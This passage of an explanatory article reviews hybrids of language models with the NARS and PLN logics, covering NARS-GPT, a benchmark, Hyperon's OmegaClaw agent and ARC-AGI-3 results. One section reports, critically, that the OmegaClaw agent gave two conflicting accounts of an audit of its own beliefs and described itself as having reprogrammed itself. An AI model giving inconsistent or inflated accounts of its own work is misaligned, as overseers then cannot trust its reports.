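The arrow means "is a kind of", the inner braces mark an individual, and the numbers are frequency and confidence. The last line is the question. Wang's deduction rule gives the answer a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. If a passenger then reports that the *Alma* turned his bicycle away, the language model adds that as a statement with frequency 0, and NARS combines it with the earlier conclusion.

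A hybrid could help most with this last step. In the DERELAB tests, GPT-5.1 rarely dropped a conclusion, even when new evidence required it, whereas NARS revises its conclusions by a fixed rule.

### Where do the truth values come from?

The revised frequency depends on how much confidence the passenger's report gets. If the report counts as a single observation (confidence 0.5), the frequency of "the *Alma* carries bicycles" falls from 0.9 to 0.66. If it gets the default confidence of 0.9, which stands for nine observations, the frequency falls to 0.21. The rules of NARS don't determine which confidence is right, so the answer to "can I bring my bicycle?" depends on a number that the language model or a default supplied. PLN would also need term probabilities, such as the share of all ferries that carry bicycles.

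Isaev and Hammer built a system from GPT-4 and OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a fast NARS engine. According to its project page, *NARS GPT*, the system gives answers with a stated certainty and the evidence behind them. A log by one user, Y A's *NARS-GPT inferences* (2024), shows how the truth values can go wrong. The user typed in a short story about a fire. "John said there was a fire" and "Carl claims there was a fire too" became statements about what John said and what Carl claimed, but "John says he extinguished the fire" became the plain statement that John extinguished it. Every statement got frequency 1.0 and confidence 0.9, whether it recorded a fact or someone's claim.

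John then said that he had used gasoline to extinguish the fire, and the system entered "John extinguished the fire" a second time. Pooling the two entries as separate sources would raise the confidence to 0.95, although both came from John. When asked who was lying, the system named Carl, "about extinguishing the fire", because the belief that he had done so had the lowest confidence, 0.094. Nobody had said that Carl extinguished anything. NARS may have inferred it from both men being terrified, since it guesses from shared properties. The user had expected it to doubt John's story about the gasoline.

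The final answer was also wrong about what the confidence value meant. In NARS, low confidence means that there is little evidence, not that someone lied. The translation had already removed the difference between saying something and doing it, so no later inference could restore it. This was a single session by someone who had found the program an hour earlier, and it cannot show how often such errors occur.

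### What NARS-GPT and a student project achieved

NARS-GPT deals with synonyms, a common problem in translation, by comparing each new term with the stored ones and reusing an old term where it can. It compares terms by embedding similarity, a numerical measure of closeness in meaning. The program's memory is outside the language model and can grow beyond the model's context window. For each question, the program selects a limited number of stored beliefs, favouring recent ones and those similar to the question, and adds them to GPT-4's prompt.

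The prompt gives GPT-4 only a selection of the beliefs, in simplified form. If a belief's frequency is below 0.5, the prompt contains its negation, and the certainty shown is the NARS confidence. A belief with frequency 0.45 and confidence 0.9 would appear as a negative statement with certainty 0.9, even though the evidence for it is almost evenly split.

The project includes scripts for testing NARS-GPT on two sets of problems, and a separate version that runs GPT-4 alone with matching prompts. One set, part 16 of the bAbI collection of short artificial stories, requires simple inductions such as guessing a swan's colour from another swan's. This would be a fair comparison on the kind of inference NARS is designed for, but the project page gives no scores from it. Even a clear win for NARS-GPT would only show that it beats GPT-4, which is several generations old.

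Two Temple University students, Goldmeer and Conley (2025), tried newer models in *Evaluating the Scalability and Reliability of a NARS-LLM Hybrid Natural Language Interface*. They used a small Mistral model to extract facts from a text, one sentence at a time. Their program translated the facts into Narsese, ran ONA, and turned the most confident results back into English for DeepSeek-R1 to read. They invented three documents so that the models could not already know the contents.

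A fable worked best, because it contained mostly simple relations such as "has" and "went to". An article about a made-up scientific effect worked moderately well. The transcript of a business meeting came out almost entirely garbled, with sentences such as "It infrastructure is 's and ovement it is from." Goldmeer and Conley blame the translation in both directions. Translating sentence by sentence may have made the results worse, since it also lowered GPT-5.2's scores when the model translated English into Prolog.

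They report, without numerical scores, that the hybrid was markedly more accurate than the language models alone because the models knew nothing about the invented subjects. A fair comparison would have given the models the documents too. They also found that inference steps became much slower as the knowledge base grew, although Wang designed NARS so that each cycle takes about the same time however much it has stored. The slowdown could come from ONA or from their own program.

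### A benchmark of 1,000 problems

The most systematic work so far is NARS-Reasoning-v0.1, a set of 1,000 problems in English that Gabriel and Wang published in April 2026. Each problem comes with a first-order logic version, a Narsese program and a label of true, false or uncertain. The problems come from ProverQA, a dataset in which a language model wrote the texts and a theorem prover checked the logic. Of the 1,000 problems, 400 take one or two reasoning steps, 300 take three to five, and 300 take six to nine. The standard split reserves 200 for testing.

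In one example, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The premises never connect being artistic with being innovative, so the label is "uncertain".

Gabriel and Wang wrote a program that converts the first-order logic into Narsese by fixed rules. It then feeds the result to ONA, lets it run for 20 inference cycles, and asks the question. A frequency of at least 0.50 counts as "true" and one of at most 0.05 as "false". Anything in between, or no answer, counts as "uncertain". If the resulting label differed from the one in ProverQA, they left the problem out.

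Because of this filter, ONA solves every problem in the benchmark with the supplied programs. The programs are therefore dependable training examples, but the perfect score does not show how often NARS solves such problems. The share of problems the filter removed would have measured this directly, but Gabriel and Wang do not report it.

The filter also hides the damage done by the conversion, because some of the rules change the meaning:

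| Original rule | Rules in the Narsese program | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| If A or B, then C | If A, then C. If B, then C. | Yes |
| If A, then B and C | If A, then B. If A, then C. | Yes |
| If A, then B or C | If A, then B. If A, then C. | No |
| If exactly one of A and B, then C | If A, then not B. If B, then not A. If A, then C. If B, then C. | No |

For example, if the third rule is that everyone in a choir sings alto or tenor, and Ana is in the choir, the Narsese program encodes that she sings both. Asked whether she sings alto, ONA would answer "true" when the correct label is "uncertain", and the filter would discard the problem. The filter keeps only problems where the error doesn't change the answer. In the fourth row, the program makes A and B mutually exclusive, though the original rule does not.

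When the program cannot translate a compound conclusion, the question covers only the first simple statement in it. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that their conversion covers a limited part of first-order logic and strengthens some statements, and that a different number of cycles or different thresholds could change which answers are "uncertain".

Another difficulty is that these problems use exact logic. Every premise is taken as true, so solving them doesn't require weighing different amounts of evidence. Each problem is translated into first-order logic before Narsese, and a theorem prover could answer it at that point. For these problems, the second translation into Narsese adds opportunities for error without adding any ability that a prover lacks.

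The labels also leave out confidence, the number that Wang considers indispensable. A nine-step chain of deductions from ten default premises ends with a confidence of about 0.35, but its conclusion is labeled as if it were well supported. A belief with one piece of evidence for it and one against has a frequency of 0.5 and would count as "true".

### What the small language model learned

Gabriel and Wang also trained Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on the benchmark. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The model reads the English text and answers A, B or C for the three labels. It doesn't write Narsese or use NARS to answer, so it is an ordinary language model trained as a classifier, not a hybrid.

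The paper describes the system's behaviour in pilot experiments as encouraging and its predictions as stable, but gives no accuracy figures. The system used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output whether or not that output is correct.

The experiment that would test the idea has been proposed but not run. A model would see only the English text, write a Narsese program, and earn a reward when ONA's answer matches the label. SAT-RL's results with an exact solver suggest that such training could work, but also that a reward based only on the answer accepts some wrong formulas. Gabriel and Wang propose combining the reward with training on the correct formulas, which should help somewhat.

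Gabriel and Wang recommend testing hybrids against language models that answer directly. The best of these models are now nearly perfect on exact logic problems of about nine steps, as the QMFOL results showed, so a hybrid has little room to do better. A benchmark meant to show the value of NARS would therefore have to use conflicting or unreliable evidence.

Other proposals would build the logic into the language model. Tangrui Li, a doctoral student, planned to present two of them at Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025). One would combine a neural network with Wang's logic to make its outputs logically consistent, but people could not easily read its internal structure, so it would lose the explainability that Wang wants. In the other, a NARS-based system would watch a language model control, for example, a robot, and learn what commands such as "go left" mean from what happens next.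 The abstract describes aims but gives no results.

### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel's own hybrid is OpenCog Hyperon, a platform for building an artificial general intelligence out of many cooperating parts. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) argue that no simple design, including one centred on a language model, will reach human-level intelligence. Hyperon's parts share a store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a graph in which a link can join more than two nodes and can point to other links. "Ann doubts that every swan is white" can therefore be stored as a link from Ann to the links that express the claim about swans.

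Programs in MeTTa, Hyperon's own language, are part of this graph, so a program can look up, reason about and rewrite other programs, as well as parts of itself. In principle, the same graph can hold a PLN rule, a fact from a document and a prompt for a language model.

Hyperon's forum lists many components of the platform, including PLN, a version of NARS in MeTTa, a library for calling language models from MeTTa programs, and a semantic parsing project that uses language models to turn text into logical forms. Other components are meant to improve speed and scale, such as an in-memory engine called MORK and a distributed AtomSpace for very large knowledge bases. The list describes what each component is for but includes no measurements of how well any of them reasons.

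OmegaClaw is the part that the public can most easily judge. It is an agent framework written in MeTTa by Patrick Hammer, one of the developers of NARS-GPT. A language model conducts the dialogue, and the AtomSpace serves as memory. Goertzel writes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that the symbolic layer is "thin but real". It still lacks sophisticated control over which inferences to draw, which PLN's designers consider the hardest part of the work. He mentions PLN only in an implementation sketch, while the agent's own messages refer to NARS's logic.

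Goertzel's evidence is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. Goertzel had written a mathematical paper, with help from GPT-5.5 Pro and other models, on when honesty benefits an intelligent agent. Botnick objected that the main theorem assumed an agent could detect its own inconsistencies, and cited an earlier audit of seven of its own beliefs, in which a colleague had found errors that it had missed. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits.

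The objection is good, but a language model that had read the paper might have made it without any symbolic layer. Goertzel did not test this by giving the paper to the same model alone. The agent's account of the audit also changed. It first reported that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that the colleague's challenge exposed them. Later it reported that the colleague caught two of seven, and it used that figure to estimate a quantity in the new theorem. The discrepancy matters because an explicit, traceable memory is supposed to be the hybrid's advantage, but Goertzel does not comment on it.

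When asked some days later whether it could build such audits into its own code, the agent answered that it had written and tested most of the parts, but they were not yet running in its continuous loop. According to the post's subtitle, the agent had reprogrammed itself.

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after a 2026 conference, Goertzel acknowledges that his team did not yet have a set of cognitive tests for its agents. He proposes adding one mechanism at a time, such as a new reasoning method, and comparing each new version with its predecessor under matched conditions. By his criteria, one impressive demonstration would not count as progress. He calls the expected cycle of self-improvement a hypothesis that remains to be demonstrated.

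To support his case for hybrids, the team needs to run the same agent with and without PLN, on fresh problems and at the same cost. The difference in results would show what PLN contributes.

### Does general reasoning need such a hybrid?

Goertzel's wider claim can be tested separately from his own software. If general reasoning requires a separate logic, language models without one should fail on unfamiliar problems. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test this because each task has its own hidden rule, which a solver must work out from a few examples or by experiment. That requires induction and abduction, which NARS and PLN add to deduction.

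ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and people can solve all of the games. Earlier in 2026, language models could do almost nothing in them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Part of the failure came from how the test handled the model's memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the model did much better when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official test software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

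GPT-6 Astra, which followed within weeks, raised the scores far more. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
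| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

These results count against the claim that reasoning about unfamiliar problems needs a separate symbolic reasoner, since Astra had none in either set-up. They partly support the hybrids' emphasis on memory. Preserving Astra's reasoning added 36 points at maximum effort, and NARS-GPT and Hyperon both offer a lasting memory outside the language model. But Astra kept its own reasoning, with no formal logic to organise it.

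Defenders of hybrids can point to Astra's symbolic notes. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and wrote the rules it discovered as compact statements. In a third set-up, where it could run code, it also wrote its own solvers. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. That makes it a hybrid in Belle and Marcus's broad sense, but the language model still controlled the process, and the logic was ordinary exact code.

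The games have fixed, deterministic rules, so one clear counterexample is enough to reject a guess. A player never has to weigh unreliable evidence against vague evidence. ARC Prize points out that the games are not open-ended like the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The scores are therefore a poor guide to whether an uncertain logic would help with doubtful evidence.

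### A symbolic program that helps a neural one

The best argument for combining the two approaches comes from outside the NARS and PLN projects. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that attempts ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

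AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. If every shape moves one square to the right, "move all shapes right" describes the examples far more briefly than a list of pixels. An evolutionary search varies candidate programs, keeps those with few errors and low complexity, and repeats. Built-in pattern matchers guide the search using basic ideas such as movement and counting.

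AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize recorded private-set scores of 24.0% for the winner, a neural system called NVARC, and 12.6% for third place, at about $0.20 per task. AlexNot's score is only roughly comparable to the third-place score because the tasks were different, but AlexNot cost less than 1/5,000 as much per task.

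Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC and reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. If NVARC alone would still score about 24%, AlexNot, a symbolic program that needs very little compute, added about seven points, presumably by solving tasks that the network missed. The two figures come from different years and possibly different tasks, so the gain is uncertain. Contest entries must also run on limited hardware, and nobody knows what AlexNot would add to a model as strong as Astra. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

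AlexNot also handles uncertainty. Several programs may fit the same few examples, so it returns a range of candidate answers weighted by approximate probability. It uses a Bayesian comparison of whole explanations, rather than attaching a strength and confidence to each statement and combining those values rule by rule.
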